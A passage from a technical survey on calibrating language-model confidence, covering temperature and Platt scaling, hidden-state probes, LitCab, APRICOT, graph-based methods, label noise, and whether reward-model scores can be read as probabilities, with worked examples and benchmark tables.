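$$p(y \mid x) = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)^{1/L}.$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and their geometric mean, the cube root of that product, is 0.71. Without taking the root, long answers would nearly always get low confidence scores. But the likelihood still depends on the wording as well as the facts. The model divides probability between "1869" and "It opened in 1869" even though they give the same date.

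Chat models' probabilities also tend to be too high. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, suggest that RLHF may be the cause, since it trains a model to write responses people like rather than match its pretraining text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in a multiple-choice answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user but as high as 60% when it appeared as the model's own.

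### Temperature and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling has one parameter, $T$. It divides every logit by $T$ before the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for option $i$. If a multiple-choice question has four options with logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0, the top option gets a probability of 0.83 at $T = 1$ and 0.58 at $T = 2$. Developers typically choose the $T$ that gives the lowest logarithmic loss on questions with known answers. Zhang, Huang and colleagues report that models trained with RLHF usually need a temperature above 2. Text generated at that temperature could be too random to use, but a developer can generate the answer at one temperature and compute the confidence at another.

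Dividing by $T$ never changes the order of the options. In *LITCAB*, Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) applied temperature scaling to Llama 2 7B on five short-answer tasks, and the accuracy of the most confident half of its answers did not change on any of them. ECE fell from 0.112 to 0.079 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but rose from 0.138 to 0.161 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. On a biography-writing task, it rose from 0.169 to 0.246. For that task, they had fitted the temperature only on correct claims, so the data contained no evidence that the model was overconfident.

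Platt scaling has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and works on any single score $s$:

$$q = \sigma(a s + b).$$

Suppose a language model's answers with a likelihood of 0.9 are right 60% of the time, and those with a likelihood of 0.5 are right 20% of the time. The logits of 0.6 and 0.2 are 0.405 and −1.386, so the fit has to satisfy

$$0.9a + b = 0.405, \qquad 0.5a + b = -1.386.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $a = 4.48$, and then $b = -3.63$. A new answer with a likelihood of 0.7 gets a confidence of $\sigma(4.48 \times 0.7 - 3.63) = \sigma(-0.49) = 0.38$. With real data the points do not lie exactly on the curve, so software looks for the $a$ and $b$ that minimize logarithmic or squared error. Because a likelihood cannot exceed 1, no answer in this example can get a confidence above $\sigma(0.85) = 0.70$. Platt scaling often restricts confidence to a narrow range like this.

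It also preserves the order of the answers, as long as $a$ is positive. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models*, applied it to the likelihoods of Llama 3 8B's answers on TriviaQA. ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.052, but AUROC was 0.591 before and after. The paper's text reports a rise in AUROC, but its table shows no change, as the formula requires. If likelihood hardly separates right answers from wrong ones, the best-fitting curve is nearly flat and assigns most answers a confidence close to the model's overall accuracy. That is enough for a low ECE, as it was for the constant model that assigned 0.6 to every answer. The Brier score after scaling was 0.276, worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would have scored.

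A third method, isotonic regression, replaces the sigmoid with a step function that never decreases. It can fit a more irregular relationship between score and accuracy, but it needs more data and cannot reverse the order of two answers either.

Developers often apply one of these methods to the output of a larger calibration model. They should fit it on examples the larger model wasn't trained on, because a model's scores are usually more extreme for its training data than for new data. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, trains a classifier on one set of statements and fits a logistic calibrator to its scores on another.

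### Probes on hidden states

To improve the order of the answers, a calibration model needs more information than one score. A probe gets it from the language model's hidden states. The simplest kind is a reward model's scalar head, applied to a hidden state $h$, with a sigmoid on the end:

$$q = \sigma(w^\top h + b).$$

A linear probe on hidden states of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 parameters, and the language model stays frozen while the probe is trained. The target is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the loss is usually cross-entropy, also called logarithmic loss.

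A 2022 probe called P(IK), short for "I know", uses a language model's hidden state at the last token of a question to predict whether the model can answer it. When Liu, Khalifa and Wang tried it on Llama 2 7B, it was less well calibrated than the model's raw likelihood on four of five tasks, as measured by expected calibration error (ECE).

Probes on newer models have done much better. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the ECE of a linear probe with the ECE of the model's stated confidence. The target is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, not whether a particular response is correct.

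| Dataset | Olmo 3 7B, stated | Olmo 3 7B, probe | Qwen3 8B, stated | Qwen3 8B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.322 | 0.031 | 0.276 | 0.030 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.380 | 0.010 | 0.549 | 0.040 |
| MATH | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.015 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.291 | 0.112 | 0.521 | 0.053 |
| MMLU (general exams) | 0.188 | 0.016 | 0.111 | 0.026 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.371 | 0.065 | 0.382 | 0.146 |

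The SimpleQA figures are probably less impressive than they look, because models of this size get few of those questions right and a probe can do well by always giving a low number. The comparison is also slightly unfair to stated confidence, because the probe was trained on correctness labels, while the stated numbers weren't adjusted using them. After isotonic regression, stated confidence was competitive with the probe.

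*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found much the same with an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts events. On the main test, the probe and the model's stated confidence were about equally good at telling good forecasts from bad ones, with AUROCs of about 0.76, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. Forecasts that the model stated with 93% confidence came true 70% of the time, and those it stated with 75% confidence came true 44% of the time. On questions from a sports news site that was not in the training data, the probe's ECE was 0.064 and the stated confidence's was 0.178.

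*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compared hidden-state probes on 4- and 8-billion-parameter models with a classifier that used only features of the text. The probes had AUROCs of 0.814 and 0.809, and the text classifier 0.778 and 0.773, so most of the signal was available without access to the model. Training the probes on the Brier score instead of cross-entropy made almost no difference to AUROC. ECE was 0.014 with cross-entropy and 0.027 with the Brier score for the smaller model, and about the same with either loss for the larger.

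A probe works only for the language model it was trained on, since another model's hidden states have different meanings and often a different length. The same restriction applies to Thermometer, a 2024 method in which a small network predicts a temperature for each task from hidden states. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) describes a calibrator that avoids this by using only features of a model's predictions, and reports that one trained calibrator works on language models and tasks it has not seen. The calibrator is for classification from examples in the prompt, so it does not yet replace a probe for open-ended answers.

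### LitCab

LitCab, the method that Liu, Khalifa and Wang introduced, adds a linear layer to the language model and uses it to adjust the logit of every token in the vocabulary:

$$z_t' = z_t + W h_t + b.$$

Here $z_t$ contains the original logits at position $t$ and $h_t$ is the last layer's hidden state. For Llama 2 7B, $W$ has 32,000 rows of 4,096 weights, or about 131 million weights, just under 2% of the model's size. The output is the length-normalised likelihood of the answer, computed from the adjusted logits.

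The training data are reference answers $y$ and wrong answers $y'$ that the model itself produced, usually three per question. The loss for each pair is

$$L = \max\big(0,\; 1 + p(y' \mid x) - p(y \mid x)\big).$$

LitCab trains on pairs of answers much as a reward model does, with correctness in place of preference. It uses the hinge loss with a margin of 1. Both confidences lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed the margin and the loss is always $1 + p(y') - p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the confidence in the right answer and $p(y')$ the confidence in the wrong one. If these are 0.3 and 0.4, the loss is 1.1. The loss falls linearly as $p(y')$ moves towards 0 and $p(y)$ towards 1. Like absolute error, it doesn't reward a confidence of 0.7 for answers that are right 70% of the time. Any improvement in calibration has to come from the limits of a single layer and a small dataset, which stop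 training from reaching those extremes.

LitCab lowered average expected calibration error (ECE) across eight tasks from 0.137 to 0.093, while temperature scaling raised it to 0.145. A large part of LitCab's gain came from QAMPARI, a task in which each question has many answers, where ECE fell from 0.290 to 0.096. Without QAMPARI, the average fell from 0.115 to 0.093. Adding temperature scaling to LitCab reduced ECE a little more on short answers, and from 0.101 to 0.083 on questions that people had typed into Google.

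Unlike temperature scaling, LitCab can change which answers rank highest in confidence, but the benefit was small. The most confident half of the answers was 46.1% accurate on average with LitCab and 45.9% with temperature scaling.

### APRICOT

Probes and LitCab need access to the language model's internals, which companies seldom allow for commercial models. *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) introduced APRICOT, which needs only text. APRICOT fine-tunes a separate encoder, DeBERTaV3, to output a probability from a question and the language model's answer. The input can also include the language model's written reasoning or stated confidence.

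OpenAssistant's reward model, described earlier, also uses a DeBERTa-v3 encoder to map a prompt and response to one number. The two models differ in their labels and loss.

The obvious label is whether the answer is right. Ulmer and colleagues prefer a target built in several steps:

1. They collect the language model's answers to about 12,000 questions and check each against a reference answer.
2. A sentence-embedding model turns every question into a vector, so that similar questions lie close together.
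3. A clustering algorithm groups the questions, with at least three in each group. One group contains three questions about fluid ounces in an imperial pint.
4. The share of right answers in a group becomes the target for every question in it.

The loss is the squared error between the encoder's output and this target. If the language model got two of the three pint questions right, all three answers have a target of 0.67, including the wrong one. This follows the definition of calibration, which concerns how often a group of answers is right. A single answer gives only a 0 or a 1. Averaging over similar questions makes the target less noisy, but it also hides any real difference between the questions in a group. For example, one group mixed questions about where golf began with a question about which ball game James Naismith invented.

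Ulmer and colleagues also trained the same encoder with cross-entropy on the plain right-or-wrong labels. The table compares both versions with the language model's own likelihood.

| Language model and dataset | Clusters: ECE | Clusters: AUROC | Right/wrong: ECE | Right/wrong: AUROC | Likelihood: ECE | Likelihood: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, TriviaQA | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
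| Vicuna 7B, CoQA | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.70 |

Vicuna is a chat model based on Llama 2, and CoQA consists of questions about a passage of text. The cluster targets gave a lower ECE every time, but the test was slightly unfair to the plain labels because the cross-entropy loss used class weights that give right and wrong answers equal total weight. GPT-3.5 gets 85% of the TriviaQA questions right, so each wrong answer counts 5.7 times as much as a right one. For an answer with an 85% chance of being right, the loss is then lowest at an output of 0.5 rather than 0.85. The weighted loss is therefore not a proper scoring rule, which may explain part of the plain labels' higher ECE.

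Some baselines have an even lower reported ECE, but a few of those figures are hard to believe. When Vicuna described its confidence in words on CoQA, its ECE was 0.00 and its Brier score was 0.45. A perfectly calibrated model cannot have a Brier score above 0.25, so the two numbers cannot come from the same set of predictions. Only 66% of the responses contained a usable statement of confidence, and the two calculations may have treated the rest differently. The AUROC was 0.48, so the statements did not help identify wrong answers.

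Li and colleagues object to methods like APRICOT because a language model is much stronger than a small encoder, so it should already avoid most of the mistakes the encoder could detect. But an encoder can be useful without knowing the answer, if it learns which kinds of question the language model gets wrong. When Ulmer and colleagues gave the encoder only the question, it still had an AUROC of 0.74 for Vicuna on TriviaQA, compared with 0.83 when it also had the answer. For GPT-3.5, the answer added almost nothing (0.71 and 0.72). However, developers must train a new encoder for each language model, because models differ in what they get wrong. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also cites a test in which GPT-3's own probabilities were better calibrated than those of a BERT model trained for the purpose.

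### Agreement among sampled answers

If a language model gives the same answer every time, the answer is more likely to be right than if it gives a different one on each attempt. The simplest way to use this is to sample several answers and take the share that agree as the confidence. If 18 of 30 answers give 1869, the confidence is 0.6. Agreement and accuracy usually rise together, but there is no reason why answers with 60% agreement should be right exactly 60% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore train a network to learn the relationship:

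1. The language model answers each question 30 times.
2. Sentence-BERT, a sentence-embedding model, turns each answer into a vector.
3. The similarity between two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The 30 answers become the nodes of a graph, and each of the 435 pairs has a connection whose weight is their similarity.
4. A clustering algorithm sorts the answers into at most three groups, numbered from largest to smallest. The group number is the only thing the network knows about an answer apart from its similarities.
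5. A graph neural network with three layers processes the graph. In each layer, every answer's vector takes in information from the other answers, with more from those that are more similar.
6. The network outputs a probability for each answer, and the loss is cross-entropy against right-or-wrong labels.

The network's input does not include the text. When Li and colleagues added the answers' embeddings to the input, the network overfitted and its AUROC on TriviaQA fell to 0.75.

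One example is the question of who plays Captain Jack Sparrow's father in the *Pirates of the Caribbean* films. Llama 3 answered David Schofield, and its other attempts included Martin Klebba, Geoffrey Rush and the correct answer, Keith Richards. The graph network gave Schofield a 0.23 probability of being correct, while APRICOT gave 0.79, close to Llama 3's own stated confidence of 80%.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages.

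| Method | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.220 | 0.591 | 0.105 | 0.651 |
| Likelihood with Platt scaling | 0.052 | 0.591 | 0.142 | 0.651 |
| Stated percentage | 0.033 | 0.663 | 0.220 | 0.672 |
| Graph statistics with Platt scaling | 0.049 | 0.842 | 0.177 | 0.783 |
| APRICOT | 0.074 | 0.723 | 0.081 | 0.823 |
| APRICOT with Platt scaling | 0.042 | 0.723 | 0.071 | 0.823 |
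| Graph neural network | 0.035 | 0.864 | 0.023 | 0.815 |

On TriviaQA, the graph network had the best combination of AUROC and ECE, although the stated percentages had a slightly lower ECE. On HotpotQA, its AUROC was slightly lower than APRICOT's, but its ECE was much lower.

The method in the fourth row computes fixed statistics from a similar graph and trains only the two Platt parameters. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was only 0.022 lower than the network's, so most of the ability to spot wrong answers there came from sampling many answers. The network mainly improved the probabilities. An even simpler trained model may also work well. Xie and colleagues vary the prompt in six ways, such as paraphrasing it or removing common words, measure how similar the answers are, and use these measurements as inputs to an ordinary logistic regression.

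#### New datasets and new models

Patterns of agreement should be similar across subjects, so a network that uses only these patterns should transfer well. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a graph network on Llama 3's TriviaQA answers and applied it to other data. The first two columns give the graph network's results when it was trained on the same kind of data as the test.

| Test answers | Graph, same data: ECE | AUROC | Graph, transferred: ECE | AUROC | APRICOT, transferred: ECE | AUROC |
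|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, CoQA | 0.013 | 0.768 | 0.077 | 0.77 | 0.154 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 0.037 | 0.732 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.197 | 0.54 |
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 0.028 | 0.816 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 0.032 | 0.754 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

After the move, the graph network still ranked answers well in three of the four cases, but its probabilities were no longer well calibrated. On CoQA, AUROC was unchanged while ECE was about six times as high. The same level of agreement apparently corresponds to a different accuracy on a different dataset. APRICOT lost most of its ability to rank answers when the dataset changed and kept more of it when only the language model changed, as one would expect of an encoder that learns which topics are difficult. Since the graph network's ranking is mostly preserved, a developer could probably recalibrate its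 probabilities with Platt scaling on a small labelled sample from the new dataset.

#### When the model repeats the same mistake

If all 30 of a language model's answers to the Suez question are the same wrong date, 1859, the graph is identical to that of a question it answered correctly 30 times, so the network has to give both the same probability. Suppose 92% of unanimous answers in the training data were right. The best output is then 0.92 for all of them, which is well calibrated on average but doesn't distinguish the wrong 8% from the rest. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't solve it. They tried rephrasing the question so that the model might not repeat a habitual answer, but this had little effect on their results.

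The problem is more serious if agreement is also the training target. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains confidence without correctness labels by minimising the Brier score against the frequency of each answer. The method assumes that the spread of a model's answers reflects its real uncertainty about which is right. When it doesn't, the model learns full confidence in a unanimous wrong answer, because the target is 1 rather than the 0 that correctness labels would give.

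### How reliable the correctness labels are

Calibration models need thousands of labelled answers, so a program usually does the labelling. For short answers, Li et al. and Ulmer et al. both use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, in both the answer and the reference answer. It converts the length of that sequence into a score between 0 and 1. An answer counts as right if it scores about 0.3 or more.

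The rule accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. If the reference is "Keith Richards", the answer "Denise Richards" shares one of two words, scores 0.5 and counts as right. If the reference is "1869", a correct 17-word sentence that includes the date scores only 0.11 and counts as wrong. Ulmer and colleagues fix the second kind of error by also accepting any answer that contains the exact reference. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) calls ROUGE-L reliable for short answers but recommends sturdier methods for long ones. For TruthfulQA, where answers are longer, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 label them.

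A person also checked answers to 600 questions from each of three datasets. The ROUGE-L labels were right 96% of the time on TriviaQA, 92% on CoQA and 89% on HotpotQA. Language models seem to label about as accurately. In *CrossHallu* (2026), an expert labelled answers in Arabic and English without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two agreed on 91.1% of items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

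A labelling error rate of 8% distorts the probabilities that a calibration model learns. Suppose the labeller is wrong 8% of the time about right and wrong answers alike. Of the answers with a 95% chance of being right, only $0.95 \times 0.92 + 0.05 \times 0.08 \approx 88\%$ will be labelled "right". A calibration model trained on these labels will learn to output 0.88 for those answers, and its ECE will look excellent because the test labels contain the same errors. Differences of one or two hundredths in ECE between methods are therefore smaller than the uncertainty in the labels.

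Label errors can also favour one method over another. With automatic labels, the graph network's AUROC on Llama 3's TriviaQA answers was 0.14 higher than APRICOT's. On the answers that a person had labelled, it was 0.80 to APRICOT's 0.77. The graph network still led on all three datasets and had the lowest ECE, but the human labels suggest that its advantage in picking out wrong answers on TriviaQA is much smaller than the main results imply.

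## Whether a reward score can be read as a probability

The pairwise ranking loss trains a reward model so that the sigmoid of the gap between two scores moves towards the probability that people prefer one response to the other. The loss does not tie a single score to correctness, even though the sigmoid of that score looks like the probability that the response is correct.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to each of two questions, and labellers prefer the higher-scoring answer both times. Both answers to the first question are wrong and score 3.1 and 1.9. Both answers to the second are right and score −0.4 and −1.6. The gap is 1.2 in each pair, so each pair has a preference probability of 0.769 and a loss of 0.263. If a sigmoid is applied to each score and the result is read as the probability that the answer is correct, the wrong answers get 96% and 87% and the right ones get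 40% and 17%. Every right answer scores below every wrong one, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.

If we subtract 3.5 from both scores for the first question and add 3.5 to both scores for the second, the wrong answers score −0.4 and −1.6, the right ones score 3.1 and 1.9, and the AUROC is 1. The loss doesn't change, because shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount preserves the gaps between them. A developer therefore can't distinguish the two models by loss alone.

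### What can go wrong with preference probabilities

The pairwise loss is the logarithmic loss for predicting which of two responses a labeller will choose, so it is a proper scoring rule for that choice. If 70% of people prefer one response to the other, the expected loss is lowest when the preferred response scores 0.85 higher, because the sigmoid of 0.85 is 0.70. A sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data would therefore learn calibrated preference probabilities, unless the preferences form cycles, which a single score per response cannot represent.

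Overfitting to a finite dataset widens the score gaps. The earlier model, which has a gap of 1.2 on every pair and ranks 75% of pairs correctly, gives the higher-scored response a probability of 0.77, only 0.02 too high. If further training doubles every score, the probability rises to 0.92 while the accuracy stays at 75%, so the ECE grows from 0.02 to 0.17. Developers also lose this calibration when they train with a margin or hinge loss.

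Even a calibrated model may be right only on average. Suppose it outputs 0.7 for 50 pairs of arithmetic answers, where 90% of people prefer the response it favours, and for 50 pairs of poems, where people split evenly. The favoured response wins 70% of the time overall, so the model is calibrated on the 100 pairs together, but it is wrong by 0.2 on each kind. If a developer uses the model only on poems, its probabilities will be too high.

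### Calibration on pairs of responses

Preference datasets usually list the preferred response first. Computing expected calibration error in that order would make a perfectly calibrated model look badly underconfident, because the first response always wins. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of reward models, avoids this by counting each pair in both orders. A pair with a reward gap of 1.2 contributes one prediction of 0.769 and one of 0.231, with opposite outcomes.

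The models in the comparison also estimate how uncertain each score is. One design trains 20 small scoring networks on the same frozen backbone, then uses the average of their outputs as the score and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. Another trains eight sets of lightweight changes to the backbone itself. A third randomly switches off parts of the final hidden state 20 times and measures how much the score varies. The fourth has a single linear head and calculates how closely the training data determine its weights.

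Each response then gets a range of scores. Suppose answer A in the Suez example scores 1.4 and answer B scores 0.6, each give or take 0.3. The gap is 0.8, but it could be as small as 0.2 or as large as 1.4, so the probability that people prefer A is 0.69, with bounds of 0.55 and 0.80.

Because each network can shift all its scores by a constant, networks can seem to disagree more than they do. Suppose one network scores the two answers 5.4 and 4.6, and another scores them −2.6 and −3.4. Both put the first answer ahead by 0.8, and the average scores are again 1.4 and 0.6. But the standard deviation of each answer's score is 5.7, so the ranges overlap almost completely and the scores appear to give no information about which answer people prefer. The penalty described earlier, on the sum of the two scores, keeps the networks' scores near the same level.

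With Qwen3 backbones of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all four designs had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 on RewardBench. The error of the bounds, which counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside them, was below 0.01. This low error does not show that the bounds are informative, because bounds of 0 and 1 would have no error.

The ECE figures slightly overstate how well calibrated the models are. The researchers discarded any settings that gave an ECE above 0.05 on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the training dataset, so they tested only models they had already selected for calibration. The smaller models' probabilities also clustered around 0.5. A model that outputs 0.5 for every pair has an ECE of zero when each pair counts in both orders, so models that stay close to 0.5 have an advantage on this measure. When the smaller models gave probabilities far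 from 0.5, they tended to be slightly overconfident.

RewardBench also lists one winner per pair and does not record how many people would choose it. If 70% of people prefer the listed winner in every pair, a model that outputs 0.7 each time predicts their preferences correctly but looks underconfident on the benchmark. To test the probabilities directly, researchers would need several votes on each pair.

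### Choosing the best of four

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested a different probability, the chance that a response is the best of four. They used the reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard that were trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. For each prompt, they converted the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, then compared these with how often each response was the correct choice. They left out the ties category, where several answers can be correct. The formula in their appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the four. Raw scores can be negative, so this division may not give valid probabilities, and the calculation presumably used $e^r$ in place of $r$, as Plackett–Luce requires.

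Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for the overall leaderboard score but still imperfect, so a developer cannot assume that the most accurate model gives the best probabilities. Among the individual categories, it was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest this is because safety and relevance vary by degree, which a score can reflect, while a small error is enough to make a mathematical answer wrong.

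They also prove that a model can give correct probabilities for which of two responses people prefer but wrong probabilities for which response in a larger set is best, and vice versa. Suppose half of a group ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. The group splits evenly on every pair, so a model that gives all three responses the same score correctly predicts 50% for each pair. It also gives each response a one-in-three chance of being ranked first, but A and C are each ranked first by half the group and B by no one. A developer who plans to pick the best of several responses should therefore test the model's probabilities for which response is best.

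### Ratings in place of a single score

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces a reward model, OPRM, that outputs a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. In place of a scalar head, it takes the language-modelling head's probabilities for the nine digits and rescales them to add up to 1. The preference probability is the chance that one response gets the higher rating:

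$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_i(s)\,\sum_{t<s} p_j(t).$$

If response A has a 70% chance of being rated 8 and a 30% chance of being rated 5, and response B is certain to be rated 6, the probability that A is better is 0.7. The reward for each response is its average rating, which is 7.1 for A and 6 for B.

A second version of the training also labels each response as bad, normal or good, and teaches the model to put its probability on ratings of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively. The table gives results for 32-billion-parameter models on RewardBench.

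| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69.6 | 26.7 |
| OPRM | 81.0 | 10.6 |
| OPRM with quality labels | 90.9 | 5.2 |

These figures are for the three quality classes, not the choice between two responses. The paper adds up the probabilities within each class and compares them with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked, so the version trained on such labels had an advantage. The baseline is named only as Qwen2.5 32B, apparently the chat model before any reward training. The fall from 26.7% to 5.2% shows that training helped, but not that OPRM is better calibrated than a Bradley–Terry model. The paper does compare the accuracy of the two losses on the same backbone, and Bradley–Terry scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower.

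### Learning from users' reactions

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without preference pairs. They took real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection and had a language model classify how users reacted to each response in their next message. The four classes they kept were rejection, correcting an error, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. This gave about 186,000 labelled responses. The reward model, built on Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters, estimates the probability that the reaction is better than each of the three lower classes. The score is 1 plus the sum of those probabilities, so it runs from 1 to 4.

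Peng and colleagues used Platt scaling to turn score gaps into probabilities. They fitted its two parameters on half of the pairs in one part of RM-Bench, a benchmark with difficult pairs, and tested on the other half. The expected calibration error was 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for ArmoRM, an older 8-billion-parameter reward model.

A low ECE after Platt scaling is weak evidence, since giving every pair a confidence of about 0.78, WildReward's accuracy on these pairs, would also produce an ECE near zero. A separate test on the same benchmark gives better evidence that the score gaps carry information. When Peng and colleagues kept only the pairs with a gap above 0.2, about half remained, and accuracy on those was 87%. Accuracy on the discarded half must have been around 70%, so a wider gap means a more reliable choice.

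The table shows why these ECE figures do not form a ranking of reward models.

| Source | What the probability refers to | Use of labels before the test | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardUQ* | One response beating another | Selected settings by ECE on other data | Below 10% |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | The quality class of one response | Trained on quality classes | 5.2% |
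| *WildReward* | The model ranking a pair correctly | Fitted a curve on half of the benchmark | 2.8% |

The test pairs also differ in difficulty. Together, these results show that preference probabilities can come within a few percentage points of observed frequencies, at least on data similar to the tuning data. They do not show that a reward model straight from training gives reliable probabilities on new kinds of prompt.

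### What a single score reveals about correctness

The loss permits any offset between prompts, but the offsets a network learns are not random. If it learns to lower the score for a contradiction in one answer, it will probably do the same for answers to other prompts. A single score may therefore carry some information about correctness.

Reward scores can be only a modest guide to which answers are correct, even when all the answers respond to the same question. Peng and colleagues tested ten reward models on PPE, a benchmark with one part based on human preferences and another on objectively correct answers. The models' accuracy ranged from 59.2% to 64.6% on human preferences and from 60.6% to 65.6% on correctness, although several of them scored above 90% on RewardBench.

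Peng and colleagues separately tested whether scores can be compared across prompts, using 948 responses from WildChat conversations held out from training. They measured how often a response that a user received well scored higher than one that a user received badly, whatever the two prompts were (the AUROC). WildReward had a much higher AUROC than reward models trained on pairs. This fits the theory, since WildReward was trained on single responses rated on a common scale. But the test favoured WildReward, because the test labels came from the same kind of conversation and the same classification process as its training labels. User reactions are also an imperfect sign of correctness, since a user who doesn't notice a wrong date may carry on happily, and the labels would count that as positive.

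The OPRM paper reports a smaller test with 100 good and 100 bad responses that experts had picked for qualities including factual accuracy. The version trained with quality labels mostly rated the good responses 7 to 9 and the bad ones 1 to 3. This shows that a score can have a meaning across prompts if the training data give it one. But these were clear cases, and the test doesn't show how the model would rate a fluent, helpful answer with one false claim, which is the harder case when someone needs to know whether an answer is correct.

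A developer could try to repair an ordinary reward model by collecting right-or-wrong labels on many prompts and applying Platt scaling to its scores. This would correct the overall level and scale, but it would leave the offsets between prompts in place because Platt scaling preserves the order of the answers. For the four answers at the start of this section, where both wrong ones outscore both right ones, the best it could do is assign each answer a probability of 0.5.

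### Reward models trained on correctness

Outcome reward models are in effect calibration models, so their output can in principle be read as a probability. The probabilities can still be wrong when the answers come from a different policy than the one used in training. Suppose a developer trains an outcome reward model on a policy that is right 80% of the time, then uses it on one that is right 30% of the time. Suppose also that right answers from the two policies look alike, and so do wrong ones. The overall odds that an answer is right fall from 4 to 0.43, a factor of about 9.3. An answer that the model gives a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9, therefore has actual odds of about 0.96, or a probability of 0.49. The order of the answers is still correct, but the probabilities are far too high.

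A process reward model scores a solution after each step, and developers often read the score as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. As with Nikulkov's token scores, that probability depends on which policy finishes the solution. The reward model's only input is the question and the steps so far, so it gives the same score whichever policy finishes the solution. If one policy would succeed 80% of the time and another 30%, the score can't be the correct probability for both.

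Some developers have people or a language model label each step by whether it is sound. A correct first step then gets a label of 1, even if the policy usually makes a mistake later. Even if a model learned these labels perfectly, its scores would be too high when read as the chance of success.

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured how large the errors are. They had six language models solve mathematics problems, stopped the solutions at each step, and had the same model complete each partial solution many times. They took the share of completions that reached the right answer as the true probability of success and compared it with the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading open process reward model. The problems came from MATH500, which resembles the reward model's training data, and from the much harder AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025.

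The scores were too high almost everywhere. Overestimates accounted for 71% to 92% of the total squared error on MATH500, depending on the language model, and for more than 96% on AIME. The table gives the ECE before and after Park and colleagues' correction. The last column shows how often each language model solved an AIME problem in one attempt.

| Language model | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after | AIME solved (%) |
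|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 | 14.1 |

### Correcting the overestimates

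The correction replaces the reward model's final layer and trains only that layer, using completions for 500 questions from the MATH training set. The new layer outputs several estimates of the probability of success, including a median and a cautious low one. If $p$ is the observed share of successful completions and $r$ the estimate, the loss for the quantile $\tau$ is

$$L_\tau = \tau\,\max(0,\,p-r) + (1-\tau)\,\max(0,\,r-p).$$

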